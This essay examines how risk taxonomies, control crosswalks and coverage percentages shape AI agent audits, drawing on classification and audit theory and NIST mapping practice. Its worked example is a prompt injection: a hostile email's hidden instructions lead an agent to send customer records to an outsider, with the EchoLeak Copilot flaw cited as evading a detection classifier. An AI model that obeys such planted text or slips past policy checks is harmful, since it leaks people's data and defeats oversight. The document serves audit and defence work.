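# How risk taxonomies and control crosswalks shape what AI agent audits notice and miss

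## How AI agent audits use risk lists and control mappings

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions through tools, such as sending email, running code or changing records. An agent audit is a structured examination of such a system that ends in recorded findings and a judgment others may rely on. Auditors often label those findings with categories from a risk list, a short published set of named risks, usually in rank order. They then connect each category to controls using a crosswalk, a table that relates items in one list, standard or law to items in another. A control is a safeguard or required practice that an auditor can check for, such as logging or least privilege (giving a system no more access than its task needs).

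A risk list reminds auditors of dangers they might forget, and a common vocabulary lets a buyer compare two reports. But a list also gives every auditor a fixed set of categories, and filling those in is easier than looking for problems.

### Who audits agents, and why

An audit of an AI agent has to cover more than the model. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that writes a standard for agents, made this point in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* distinguishes the agent from the "agentic system" it operates through, which includes prompts, data, memory, tools, permissions, human overseers and other agents. AIUC argues that assessing the model alone cannot establish whether a particular deployment is under proper control. That seems right, because the same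 model poses different risks in a chat window than in a mailbox with access to the customer database.

Developers check their own agents first. Microsoft, for instance, publishes a table that links every rule in its starter policy packs to a risk on the agent list of OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a security community). Buyers, such as a bank that rents an agent, want to know how it behaves in their own systems and with their own permissions. Certifiers sell an outside opinion. Under AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, accredited external auditors assess the controls, AIUC runs recurring technical tests, and AIUC then issues the certificate. BSI, a certification body, audits governance, policies and operational controls in this scheme, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

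Insurers want audits because they have to price the risk of an agent's mistakes. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC planned to combine the standard and the audits with liability insurance, priced according to how safe the system is. Regulators can rely on audits done by others. The Financial Stability Board's draft practices for financial firms discuss audit rights, pooled audits and certifications. AIUC discloses a commercial interest in outside assurance and says a certificate should never replace a firm's own judgment.

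Twelve pages on one bug can help a developer, but not an underwriter who has forty applicants to compare. The pressure to reduce audit findings to categories and percentages probably comes mostly from readers like the underwriter.

### The documents auditors draw on

OWASP's GenAI Security Project publishes the two risk lists that matter most here, both compiled by expert volunteers. The first covers applications built on large language models (LLMs) and dates from 2023. Its current edition, *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), ranks prompt injection (text that manipulates a model into unintended behaviour) first. The second, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* (2025), covers agents. Its ten categories, coded ASI01 to ASI10, are Agent Goal Hijack, Tool Misuse and Exploitation, Identity and Privilege Abuse, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities, Unexpected Code Execution, Memory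 and Context Poisoning, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication, Cascading Failures, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation, and Rogue Agents.

MITRE ATLAS, from the American non-profit MITRE, is a much longer catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques against AI systems. The other documents concern what organisations do about risk, and a comparison by the software vendor Dataiku sets out how they differ in legal force. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, is voluntary and sorts the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for the management system a company builds around its AI, and companies can be certified against it. The EU AI Act is a law with binding duties for high-risk systems. AIUC-1 is a private standard specifically for agents, and its July 2026 release has 51 live requirements, ranging from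 a policy on input data to guardrails against catastrophic misuse.

ASI01 describes something that can go wrong, a requirement in AIUC-1 describes something to build or do, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company runs itself. A crosswalk puts all of these in neighbouring cells, and how useful a link between two cells is depends on how the entries are related. An open-source project, *genai security crosswalk*, maps the ten agentic categories to 23 frameworks. AATMF's *One framework. All the standards* states the promise of crosswalks most plainly. It maps a catalogue of attack techniques to five frameworks "so a single finding speaks every language."

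### One hostile email, from evidence to coverage figure

Suppose a company gives an agent an email account and read access to its customer records. An outsider sends the account a message with hidden instructions. When an employee asks the agent to summarise the morning's mail, the agent mistakes the hidden instructions for part of its task and forwards customer records to the outsider.

The scenario is close to a real flaw. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral describe a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider with no login extract data by sending one crafted email, without the victim having to click anything.

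The auditor's first job is to establish what happened. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) examine a similar case in which an agent queries customer records and sends an email that discloses too much. They argue that a defensible verdict needs five things: the action, its context, whether it broke a stated policy, who or what was responsible, and some guarantee that nobody has altered the record. Any one of these can be missing while the rest look fine. For example, a log might show the database query and the sent email but omit that a policy check blocked an earlier draft, that the agent rewrote it, and that a person approved the second version. The auditor then cannot tell whether the agent followed the rule or tried to get around it. For such cases, Nian and colleagues allow a third verdict, "undecidable", in addition to "comply" and "violate".

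If the evidence holds up, the auditor has a finding, meaning one distinct problem and the evidence for it, not yet assigned to a category. In this case, the finding might read, "Text in an incoming email caused the agent to send customer records to an outside address, and no approval step blocked it."

Next comes the category, and there is more than one candidate.

| Category | What in the email case fits it |
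|---|---|
| Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) | Hidden text changed the task from summarising mail to sending records |
| Tool Misuse and Exploitation (ASI02) | The agent put a permitted email tool to a harmful use |
| Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03) | The agent acted with access far wider than a summary needs |
| Prompt injection (LLM list, first) | The attack came in as text that the model read as instructions |
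| Sensitive information disclosure (LLM list, second) | Customer data reached an outsider |
| Excessive agency (LLM list, third) | The agent could send data outside the company without asking anyone |

In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario file the Copilot flaw under ASI01. But ASI01 overlaps with ASI02. In *Agentic Security*, the slides that Sotiropoulos (2026) uses to explain the list illustrate both risks with an attacker's text that leads an agent to send data outside. OWASP also accepts several labels for one exploit. The OWASP GenAI Security Project aligns every entry in its roundup of exploits from the third quarter of 2026 to both of its lists.

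Once the auditor has chosen a category, they look up the controls. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *AIUC-1* (2026) maps agentic risks to AIUC-1 requirements and back. It also names eight areas where AIUC-1 may need new or expanded requirements, so a crosswalk can reveal gaps as well as links. The email bears on at least seven requirements, judging only by their wording: limits on the agent's data access (A003), prevention of personal-data leaks (A006), adversarial testing (B001), detection of hostile input (B002), prevention of unauthorised actions (B006), restrictions on unsafe tool calls (D003) and outside testing of tool calls (D004).

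An auditor can't tell from these links which control failed, or whether any was missing. The Copilot attack evaded a classifier that Microsoft had deployed to catch this kind of injection. An auditor could have correctly recorded that detection of hostile input was present, and the data could still have leaked. AIUC's own worked example, about an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund, covers much more than whether a control is present. It goes from the risk to the control's objective, then to evidence that the control is in place (configuration, transaction limits, tool-call records), then to an independent test of whether the agent can be made to misbehave, and finally to a recorded decision about the remaining risk.

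The last step is the coverage claim. Coverage is the share of a chosen set of items that a test, tool or framework addresses, under a stated rule for what counts as addressed. Sunglasses' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026*, a page from the maker of a detection tool, reports that the tool covers six of the ten agentic risks, partly covers one and does not cover three. The page for another testing tool, *Is Your AI Agent Ready for AIUC-1?*, reports coverage of 15 of 20 AIUC-1 requirements and 100% for Security, where it lists four requirements. The July 2026 release of AIUC-1 has ten in its security series. Part of the difference may come from the date of the page, or from a decision to count only what a tool can test, but a reader who sees "100%" can't tell. The coverage claim also leaves out the email itself, since a tool can cover all ten risks on a list even if the agent it tests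 forwards customer records to strangers.

The seven requirements can also lead to double counting, which means treating one finding or control as several because it sits under several categories or requirements. A report might count one email as seven failed requirements, or credit a single approval step before outgoing mail in several rows. AIUC's illustrative mapping of its standard to the Financial Stability Board's twelve practices lists a single control, approval of system changes, under five practices, and adversarial testing under three. AIUC does not add up these entries, but someone who did would count one set of approval records as five pieces of evidence.

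### Where a list can change an audit

A list can affect an audit before there are any findings, when the auditor sets the scope and picks the tests. Sensiba, an audit firm that offers AIUC-1 engagements, begins by defining the agent and reviewing its architecture. The AIUC-1 standard then calls for a risk taxonomy (a set of risk categories organised by some principle) that fits the system's capabilities and setting, and for outside testers to use it to define the scope of their tests. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* describes security teams using the LLM list as a "coverage checklist" when they model threats and attack their own systems. A list is most likely to help at this stage, because a team that had never heard of hidden instructions in email will now plant some and see what the agent does.

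A risk list can also harm an audit by using up limited hours. Testing an agent that works alone for Insecure Inter-Agent Communication takes time that could have gone to something the list leaves out. A category gap is a kind of failure that fits no category on the list in use. A possible example is an agent that cancels the wrong customer's order because it confused two similar names, with no attacker involved. Gaps matter more when a list is popular. The 2026 LLM list passed 10,000 downloads in its first 48 hours, according to the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), and auditors who all start from one list will tend to share its omissions. AIUC similarly warns that relying on a small number of testing methods is a possible source of "correlated false confidence".

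Labelling a finding comes too late to help the auditor discover the problem, but the label can affect how the problem is fixed. If the auditor calls the email case Agent Goal Hijack, the engineers will probably work on filtering incoming text. If the auditor calls it Identity and Privilege Abuse, they will look at why a mail-summarising agent could read the whole customer database. Labels also affect which problems appear most common across many findings. Nian and colleagues report on a scan of six open-source agent projects that produced 617 security findings, 64% of them under Tool Misuse. The scanner uses a fixed set of detection rules that its makers had mapped to OWASP's categories, so the 64% depends on how the rules are spread across those categories as well as on the faults in the code. Unvalidated input to tools may still be that common.

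Someone then totals the results by category for readers who will never see the evidence. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, a vendor's glossary entry, includes documenting risk for auditors and boards among the uses of the two lists. These totals can be honest and useful. Sunglasses, for example, names its three gaps, so a buyer can test them. But totals can also make an audit look more thorough than it was, because ten trivial tests, one per category, fill more of the table than a week spent testing the one tool that could empty a bank account.

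The same risk list can help a tester find a problem and later obscure how little was tested. A tester may plant a hostile email because the list includes goal hijacking, and the auditor may then use the list's wording to report "Agent Goal Hijack: tested", without showing that the tester planted only one email and never varied its wording.

### What would count as an answer

"More thorough" can mean, fairly strictly, that auditors with the list find more real and serious problems than they would have found with the same effort and no list. The comparison has to hold effort fixed because extra time can make almost any aid look useful. The people judging seriousness also can't use the list as their standard, or they will automatically discount problems outside it. The cleanest test would give two groups of auditors the same number of hours to examine the same agent, with the same known faults,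 including some outside the list, and let only one group use the list.

An audit is "checkbox-driven" when effort and credit follow the list's rows whether or not problems lie there. A researcher can test for this by adding a row for a risk the agent cannot have and checking whether auditors still spend hours on it and get credit for it. The researcher can also remove the row for a fault the agent does have and check whether anyone still finds the fault. In real audits, where nobody can edit the list, a researcher can compare the hours and tests spent on each category with where confirmed problems later turn up.

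A risk list might both help an audit team find more of the problems it covers and lead the team to miss more of the others. Whether the team finds more or fewer serious problems overall depends on how many the list leaves out.

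## What theories of classification and auditing predict

Scholars of classification would expect every risk list to leave something out. In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) studied how people classify diseases, nursing work and, under apartheid, one another. They found no working system that met the requirements of an ideal one. Their book and the literature on auditing give several reasons to expect problems when auditors work from lists, while Star's earlier research on cooperation gives a reason to expect lists to help. These scholars were writing about hospitals, museums and universities, so their theories offer only guesses about AI agents, but those guesses can be precise enough to test.

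### Ideal and working classifications

A classification system, for Bowker and Star, is a set of boxes into which people put things in order to do some kind of work. An ideal one would have three properties:

- It follows one consistent principle. A family tree sorts people by descent, and someone who files letters by date sorts them by time.
- Its categories are mutually exclusive, so each object fits exactly one box.
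- It is complete. A botanist who comes across an unknown plant names it and doesn't pretend it isn't there.

People fall short of all three, often for sensible reasons. Librarians who shelve by subject still put bestsellers on a rental shelf and lock up rare books. Doctors disagree about where a controversial disease belongs. Complete records cost money, so an official may notice an anomaly but find it too expensive to add.

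OWASP's agentic list mixes principles in the same way. Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities is defined by where a weakness came from, Agent Goal Hijack by what happened to the agent, and Cascading Failures by how the trouble spread. A poisoned plug-in that takes over one agent and, through it, three others fits all three categories. An auditor can correctly give this one finding all three labels because the categories don't exclude each other, which makes double counting easy.

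Bowker and Star's main example is the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the World Health Organization's list of diseases and causes of death, which officials have revised roughly every ten years since the 1890s. Because the ICD follows at least four overlapping principles, many people have called it a nomenclature, meaning an agreed set of names with no sorting principle behind it. The street names of Paris are a nomenclature, since some streets are named after battles, some after plants and some after politicians. These names work well for finding a street, but visiting one street of each kind would not justify reporting 100% coverage of the city.

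The original ICD had about 200 entries because that was the most that would fit on the large census sheets then in use. A list of exactly ten agent risks is similarly unlikely to match the number of ways agents can go wrong.

### How doctors fill in death certificates

Making the list longer does not easily solve the problem. In 1927 a manual on simultaneous causes of death listed some 8,300 terms, which allowed 34 million combinations. A complete guide to filling in the certificate would have run to 61 volumes of a thousand pages each, for a task that most physicians find boring. Bowker and Star write that people do "the doable job" rather than the ideal one. Studies of death certificates repeatedly show that doctors have favourite categories, which vary by region, and that autopsy findings, when available, often differ from the code on the form.

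An auditor with many findings to label and a deadline is in much the same position. For example, a tester who usually works on prompt injection will probably label many findings as Agent Goal Hijack.

Shame and money also affect the choice. If the family will read the certificate, a doctor may record syphilis as heart failure or suicide as a stroke, so some countries keep a separate anonymous record. Bowker and Star also describe an academic who met with her psychoanalyst each year to choose a diagnosis for the insurance form. It had to be serious enough for the insurer to pay but harmless if it leaked. They chose obsessive-compulsive because no university would hold that against a professor.

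People's interests also affect how finely they want to divide categories. At one health insurance company, doctors wanted narrow categories so they could bill for each procedure separately, while data-entry staff and hospital administrators wanted broad ones. Audits create the same incentives. A testing firm that wants to look productive benefits from splitting one fault into several, and a developer who wants a clean report benefits from combining several into one, and both can do this without saying anything false.

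### What the "other" box hides

A residual category, such as "other" or "not elsewhere classified", holds items that fit no other category. *Residual Categories* (Star, 2010) describes using one as discarding information that someone has judged irrelevant, useless or out of scope. Its examples of residual answers include "don't know", "refused to answer" and "response outside scope". A single box marked "other" merges these different facts. In an agent audit, that box could hold a new kind of failure, a case with thin evidence and a test that nobody had time to finish.

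People seldom examine what is in residual categories. Star's explanation is that these categories are convenient because they let people get on with their main problem. Some designers set formal rules for what goes in them, but important cases can still end up there. The standard list of occupations in Australia and New Zealand has 77 "not elsewhere classified" groups, and an occupation goes in one if too few people hold it. Star points out that this rule makes "Prime Minister" a residual occupation. A similar rule for diseases would put a rare case of bubonic plague in a residual category.

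She argues more broadly that counting common things and watching for rare, important ones require different systems. A risk list that keeps only frequent problems can describe each one accurately and still omit a rare disaster.

The makers of the ICD knew they would always need residual categories and decided to scatter them. "Not elsewhere classified" appears throughout the list but never as a top-level heading, so the uncertainty isn't concentrated in one disease. This is reasonable, but it hides the total uncertainty from readers. The statistician Jacques Bertillon estimated that more than half of the causes of death in Paris in 1900 would have been "other" if all the residual categories had been combined.

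OWASP's list of ten agentic risks has no residual category, such as "other". An auditor whose finding fits none of the ten can stretch one to cover it or leave it out of the table, and either way the table won't show that the list had no category for it.

A bad category can do as much damage as a missing one. Star describes how a rare cancer that doctors knew mainly from elderly men began to appear in young men in San Francisco in the late 1970s. One early name for their condition was "gay-related immune deficiency". Blood transfusion recipients and health workers had it too, but their cases went unexplained and unclassified for several years. Anyone who took the name literally had no reason to connect those cases to the young men's. An engineer who sees the label "Agent Goal Hijack" could likewise look for an attacker when the agent simply misread an invoice.

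### How categories become invisible

Bowker and Star call it "naturalisation" when people forget that somebody made a category and could have made it differently. People who have used the categories for years stop noticing them, though newcomers still find them odd. The arguments behind the categories end up in an archive, if anyone kept them, while the categories themselves remain in forms and software that are hard to change.

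People can rearrange the world to fit their categories until the categories look right, which Bowker and Star call convergence. If clinics record only physical symptoms and offer only physical treatments, every illness will look purely physical. Something similar could easily happen with audits of AI agents. Suppose the audit template has fields for ten risks, the testing tools test for those ten, and the incident database files every incident under one of them. After a year, the database will seem to show that nearly all problems belong to those ten risks.

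Naturalisation also makes figures from different places look comparable when they aren't. In an example from the book, one clerk thinks of abortion as a crime and leaves it out of a medical database, while another thinks of it as a routine procedure and enters it. A third person later compiles the totals for a court case and can't tell that the two sets of records were kept differently. A buyer who compares two agent audits has the same problem. If one firm files every leaked record under Identity and Privilege Abuse and the other files them under Tool Misuse, the buyer will conclude that the agents have different weaknesses.

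Categories only partly determine what people notice. Bowker and Star accept that reality doesn't always fit a classification, and that people work around categories that don't suit them. If an agent deletes the customer database, somebody will notice whether or not the form has a field for it. Invisible categories should do the most harm when failures are hard to notice, such as when an agent gives slightly wrong refunds for months.

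### Why checking drifts toward paperwork

An auditor can't watch everything an organisation does. In *The Audit Society*, Power (1999) traces the rise of auditing to political demands for accountability and control, and argues that audits can't easily deliver what people now expect of them. LSE, where Power is a professor, summarises the underlying change as a move by governments from direct control to regulators and organisations' own internal controls.

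The drift then happens in a few reasonable steps. The auditor examines the organisation's controls because the activity itself is too large to observe. The organisation needs controls that leave evidence, so it introduces measures and records that the auditor can read. Staff spend time on the records, including some they would otherwise have spent on the activity, which the auditor still hasn't seen. Power describes the resulting performance as "formalized and made auditable", and argues that audits often have dysfunctional effects on the audited organisations.

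The anthropologists Cris Shore and Susan Wright experienced this in British universities. In *Cris Shore and Susan Wright discuss their book, Audit Culture* (2026), they recall that pressure to attend to measured things such as productivity and savings pulled them away from teaching, research and the care of students. Meanwhile, schools, universities and charities across the country were producing records and minutes for outside auditors. As academics, Shore and Wright are not neutral judges of university audits, but they describe the mechanism clearly from the inside.

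Paperwork can also stop matching what it certifies. In the nineteenth century, ships that had called at ports on the way back from Mecca had to wait in quarantine before they got a "clean bill of health". The wait was expensive, and a black market in clean bills soon appeared. Star met a homeless man in San Diego who sold his prescribed HIV drugs to buy food, while the statistics counted him as a patient receiving treatment.

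Auditors of AI agents can easily verify that a control exists but miss that it doesn't work. For example, they can confirm in minutes that a person must approve outgoing email, but they need much longer to learn that the person approves four hundred messages a day without reading them.

A small calculation shows how far an audit can drift toward document checks even when the auditor is honest. Suppose an audit has eight equally weighted rows. Five need only documents and take two hours each. The other three need tests of the agent's behaviour and take twenty hours each. An auditor with forty hours who starts with the documents completes all five of those rows plus one behavioural test, and reports 75% of rows complete. An auditor who starts with the behavioural tests completes two and reports 25%. The second report may well be more valuable, but the first is easier to sell because its completion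 rate is higher.

Maltby disputes Power's diagnosis in *There is no such thing as audit society*, though she grants that his terms have had extraordinary success. Power has since developed his theory in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2021), where he argues that keeping an audit trail shapes the people who keep it, so that they go on producing auditable accounts. This would explain why auditing keeps growing despite its critics. But he also concludes that auditing doesn't inherently subvert value and may enhance it. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), he offers this model as an answer to earlier criticisms.

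The drift could be weaker for agents than for universities. Committee members write minutes knowing who will read them, while software can log an agent's tool calls as they happen, so that log is much closer to the activity. But people still decide what to log and whether anyone reads it. Field studies of compliance audits are well suited to checking how strong the drift is.

### One scale for unlike things

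Espeland and Stevens (1998), in *Commensuration as a Social Process*, define commensuration as "the comparison of different entities according to a common metric". A coverage percentage is a simple case. Give each of the *n* rows on a list a credit *c* of 1 if the tool covers it and 0 if it doesn't. Then

coverage = (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ) / *n*

and every row is worth exactly 1/*n*. On a ten-row list, a tool that covers Insecure Inter-Agent Communication but misses Tool Misuse gets the same 90% as a tool with the opposite gap, provided both cover the rest. For an agent that works alone and can make bank transfers, the two tools are nowhere near equal. Nobody would defend that trade in words, but anyone who averages the rows makes it.

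The average loses differences in kind: whether anyone can undo the harm, who suffers it, and whether this particular agent could cause it. Weights can restore some of this, but somebody has to decide how many wrongly cancelled orders equal one leaked medical record, and a reader who sees only the final score won't know that anyone decided it. Espeland and Stevens analyse commensuration as a form of power, and here whoever sets the weights has a large say in what engineers fix first.

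They also discuss what is at stake when people call something incommensurable. An auditor does this by writing that any agent able to move money without approval fails, however well it scores on other rows, such as logging.

An underwriter eventually has to combine unlike risks into a single number, the premium. The underwriter can choose when to combine them, and loses less information by doing so last, while the separate findings are still available.

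### Why a loose category can help

Vagueness also has uses. *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) examines a zoology museum at Berkeley between 1907 and 1939. The people it depended on included a director, a patron, university administrators, amateur collectors and trappers, and the online guide *Boundary Objects* explains that each had different concerns. They cooperated anyway. A dead bird meant different things to an amateur bird-watcher and a professional biologist, but both could work with it.

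Star and Griesemer called such things boundary objects. A boundary object has enough common structure for several groups to recognise it, and is flexible enough for each group to adapt it to its own work. It is loosely defined when groups share it, and each group defines it more strictly for its own use.

People in different jobs can use the same risk category in different ways. For a developer, Identity and Privilege Abuse might mean a ticket with a list of permissions to remove. For an auditor, it might mean a test with a pass condition, and for an insurer, a class of losses with a price. The three can discuss one finding under that heading and then return to their own versions of the category. If they had to agree on an exact definition first, they might never discuss the finding.

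A category needs more than vagueness to work as a boundary object, however. In a later paper, *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !*, Star complained that most users of the concept had seized on its flexibility and neglected the rest, including the movement between loose shared uses and precise local ones. An auditor who sends a developer the code "ASI03" without evidence has supplied only the loose shared category. According to Bowker and Star, the concept also suits partners who are roughly equal. An insurer that refuses to cover anyone who won't use its categories has imposed a standard, and the smaller parties will probably fill in the form and keep their real records elsewhere.

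Lists can also bring neglected things into view. *Sorting Things Out* describes a classification of nursing work by researchers in Iowa. Hospitals had usually bundled nursing into the price of the room, which led one nurse to protest, "I am not a bed!" The researchers listed 336 nursing interventions, each with a definition and a set of activities, including easily forgotten work such as preparing a patient for grief. The list gave the profession a record of its work and could help people compare nursing across hospitals. But it could also help managers police each task, and nobody was sure how to record nurses' use of humour.

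Nurses in the field tried out the categories on their list and proposed new ones, and the list grew by more than fifty interventions within a few years. Doctors filling in death certificates had no such control over the ICD. This difference probably matters a good deal, because a risk list should have fewer lasting gaps if people who encounter cases that don't fit can get categories added for them.

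### Six predictions

These theories conflict less than they seem to, and all six predictions below could be true. The first four are unfavorable to lists.

1. Auditors will force findings that fit no category into the nearest one. The hardest cases should be no-adversary failures, meaning harm or error that no attacker triggered, because so many of the categories on security lists assume an attacker. It would count against this if auditors with a "none of these" option used it for most of the misfits.

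2. Auditors will disagree most where categories rest on different principles, such as how an attack got in and what harm it did. The measure is inter-rater agreement: how often independent people give the same item the same label, usually corrected for chance. High agreement on exactly these findings, among people who had not trained together, would count against the prediction.

3. Effort will move toward rows that are easy to evidence. It would count against this if timesheets showed that auditors spend their hours where the agent could do the most damage, even when the only useful evidence comes from slow tests of behaviour.

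4. High coverage scores and complete records will be weak guides to how an agent behaves. This fails if high-scoring agents go wrong clearly less often than low-scoring ones in tests by outsiders who chose their tests without the list.

5. People with a list will find more of the problems on it than people without one, given the same hours. No difference, or a worse result for the people with the list, would count against this. A gain here could still come with a loss on unlisted problems, which psychologists have studied in experiments on omitted categories.

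6. A shared label will help developers, auditors and insurers act on a finding, as long as the evidence comes with it. It would count against this if groups working from a plain description, with no label, agreed just as quickly on what had happened and who should fix it.

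## How security control crosswalks work and where equivalence fails

Companies were using crosswalks long before anyone audited an AI agent, and the older ones show most clearly which conclusions a link between two rows can support. The best-documented example maps SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls for US federal agencies, to ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security. NIST changed its method for this mapping and later published general rules for making such mappings.

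### Assess once, report many times

A company that handles card payments and sells to both the US government and European banks may have to satisfy SP 800-53, ISO/IEC 27001 and PCI DSS, the payment card industry's standard. All three include rules about user accounts. A crosswalk lets the company collect its list of accounts once and use it for all three standards, instead of having three assessors ask the same administrator for the same list.

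*National Online Informative References (OLIR) Program* (Keller, Quinn and colleagues, 2024) describes how analysts compared such documents by hand. They might copy two documents into a spreadsheet, use the section headings as a starting point and read each requirement. Different analysts reached different answers, and many duplicated a great deal of each other's work.

Some organisations now write a single internal set of controls and map it to external requirements "to demonstrate coverage", a use listed in slides from the OSCAL Foundation (2025). OSCAL is a machine-readable format for documents about controls. According to NIST's *OSCAL Control Layer*, mapping is economical because assessors can infer results for one standard from the results and evidence they already have for another. This inference also introduces errors.

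Early crosswalks gave people little basis for the inference. Open Security Architecture, a community project, published one that maps an older edition of SP 800-53 to three other standards. Its row for account management contains only the control's name and four codes (6.2.2, DS5.4, 7.1.3 and AC-2), with no explanation of how the controls are related.

### From shared topics to shared intent

NIST's own early method was not much stricter. NIST explains in Appendix H of *Security and Privacy Controls for Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, Revision 4) that its analysts used to take the main topic of each control and look for a similar topic in the ISO standard. This produced a map of relationships "rather than a mapping of equivalent security control requirements". Topic matching works well as an index for finding, say, the ISO rules on user accounts, but two rules on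 the same topic can require very different things.

NIST had to redo the tables because a new edition of ISO/IEC 27001 came out in October 2013, after NIST had finished Revision 4. It also changed the criteria, as it announced in *Draft Special Publication 800-53, Revision 4, Appendix H*. Under the new criteria, an organisation that implements the NIST control should satisfy the intent of the ISO control, and vice versa, and the two controls should result in "an equivalent information security posture".

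NIST told organisations not to assume equivalence from its mapping tables alone, and it admitted that some subjectivity remained. For example, its analysts judged contingency planning in SP 800-53 and business continuity management in ISO/IEC 27001 to be similar but not the same. They also found that SP 800-53 covers who has approved the movement of information between any source and any destination, while ISO/IEC 27001 deals with connected networks. An agent that copies customer records from a database into an email would clearly fall under the SP 800-53 control, but perhaps not under the ISO/IEC 27001 one.

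### One part out of three

NIST's clearest example concerns responsibilities. ISO control A.6.1.1 requires that "all information security responsibilities shall be defined and allocated". NIST's analysts linked it to PM-10, Security Authorization Process, which requires an organisation to do three things:

- manage the security state of its systems through an authorization process, in which designated officials accept the risk of running each system
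- designate people for specific roles in risk management
- integrate the authorization process fully into a risk management programme for the whole organisation

A.6.1.1 matches only the part of PM-10 about roles. A company could satisfy it with a good chart of who is responsible for what. If the crosswalk paired the two controls without qualification, the company might conclude that it had met PM-10 too, even if no official had ever authorized a system. If PM-10's three parts count equally, the company would deserve only a third of the credit the pairing implies. Even a third may be too much, because naming people is probably the easiest part.

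In its table from SP 800-53 to ISO/IEC 27001, NIST puts an asterisk after an ISO control that does not fully satisfy the intent of the NIST control beside it. For example, the entry for PM-10 reads "A.6.1.1*". When an ISO control matches only an optional add-on to a NIST control, NIST names the add-on so that nobody claims credit for the base control.

The asterisk is easy to add and prevents the worst misreading, but it doesn't show how much of the NIST control the ISO control covers. An ISO control that covers nine tenths of a NIST control gets the same mark as one that covers a tenth, and the reader has to open both documents to find out which part is missing. An asterisk is also easy to lose. A copy of the appendix on another site, *International Information Security Standards*, lists the ISO matches for controlled maintenance and third-party personnel security without the asterisks they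 have in NIST's PDF. Somebody may have dropped them or copied a different version, but either way, an auditor who relied on that page would give full credit where NIST gives partial credit.

### What a link can mean

In NIST's general guidance, *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) complain that many existing mappings don't specify how two items are related. They give the example of a control called Identity Governance linked to NIST's control for account management. The two might be equivalent or merely overlap, or one might be a component of the other, help to achieve it, or have to come before it. A mapping like this saves people "a little time" by pointing them to relevant text, but they still have to read both documents to learn what the link means.

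Scarfone and colleagues sort mappings into four styles. Several of their examples use NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a shorter document that lists desired security outcomes.

| Style | What each link records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concept crosswalk | The two items are related somehow | A risk assessment outcome in the framework, and a control on security assessments |
| Supportive | One item helps to achieve the other, or the two are identical, equivalent or contrary | A certificate authority, which issues digital credentials, supports the management of identities |
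| Set theory | How the content of the two items overlaps, and on what basis | Two outcomes on physical access, one broader than the other |
| Structural | One item sits inside the other in a hierarchy | A category and one of its subcategories |

A concept crosswalk, in NIST's terms, is the simplest kind of mapping, although people call all of these mappings "crosswalks". It suits someone who wants to point readers to more information or who has little time. The supportive style is much more useful for deciding credit, because the mapper can specify whether the supporting item is an *example of* how to achieve the other, is *integral to* it, or merely *precedes* it.

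In a mapping that Scarfone and colleagues quote, an identity governance system is "integral to" account management but only "precedes" information flow enforcement. A company could therefore have perfect records of who holds which account and still let data flow anywhere. A crosswalk without these labels would show both links as the same.

Anyone can turn a richer mapping into a concept crosswalk by deleting the column that describes the relationships, but adding those descriptions back requires an expert to reread the documents. A company that buys a spreadsheet containing only codes may be looking at a careful mapping from which someone has deleted the relationship descriptions.

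### The five set relations

The set theory style allows the most exact reasoning. Treat each control as the set of things it demands, and number the demands. NIST then allows five relations between control A and control B:

- **Equal:** both have the same content, as with A = {1, 2} and B = {1, 2}.
- **Subset of:** B contains everything in A and more, as with A = {1} and B = {1, 2}.
- **Superset of:** A contains everything in B and more, as with A = {1, 2} and B = {1}.
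- **Intersects with:** the two overlap, but each also has something the other lacks, as with A = {1, 2} and B = {2, 3}.
- **Not related to:** the two share nothing, as with A = {1} and B = {2}.

An organisation that meets control A also meets all of control B only when A is equal to B or a superset of it. If A is a subset, the organisation has done part of B. If the two intersect, it has done part of B plus some work that B does not require. A.6.1.1 and PM-10 intersect. Both cover roles in risk management, but A.6.1.1 also covers every other security responsibility, and PM-10 has two other parts that A.6.1.1 does not cover.

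A mapper must also state the basis of the comparison, called the rationale. Syntactic comparisons are based on wording, semantic ones on meaning, and functional ones on the results of carrying out the control. Scarfone and colleagues compare two outcomes about managing identities that differ only in word order and in whether they say "users" or "individuals". The two outcomes intersect when compared by wording, but they are equal in meaning if "users" and "individuals" cover the same people in their respective documents.

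The choice of rationale can reverse the relation between two controls. NIST compares "Implement TLS" with "Implement TLS version 1.2 or above", where TLS is a protocol for encrypting connections. The looser control is a subset of the stricter one when compared by wording, because it requires less, but a superset when compared by function, because it allows four versions of TLS (1.0 to 1.3) and the stricter control allows two. Both answers are correct, since the first comparison counts requirements and the second counts the permitted ways of meeting them.

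A company running TLS 1.3 passes both controls, and one running TLS 1.0 passes only the looser one, so credit can safely pass from the strict control to the loose one. But an auditor who sees only the word "superset" could easily send the credit the wrong way. (All the sets of numbers here are sets of demands.)

### What NIST's catalogue of mappings guarantees

NIST runs a public catalogue of mappings, the National Online Informative References (OLIR) programme. When it launched a draft of the programme, NIST said there was no standardised way to show how an item in one document relates to an item in another, ExecutiveGov reported. Outside experts now submit mappings to NIST documents in a fixed format, and NIST screens each submission and opens it to public comment for 30 days. In February 2026, P-SSCRM (2026), a framework for managing software supply chain risks, announced that the programme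 had accepted its mapping to NIST's guidance on secure software development.

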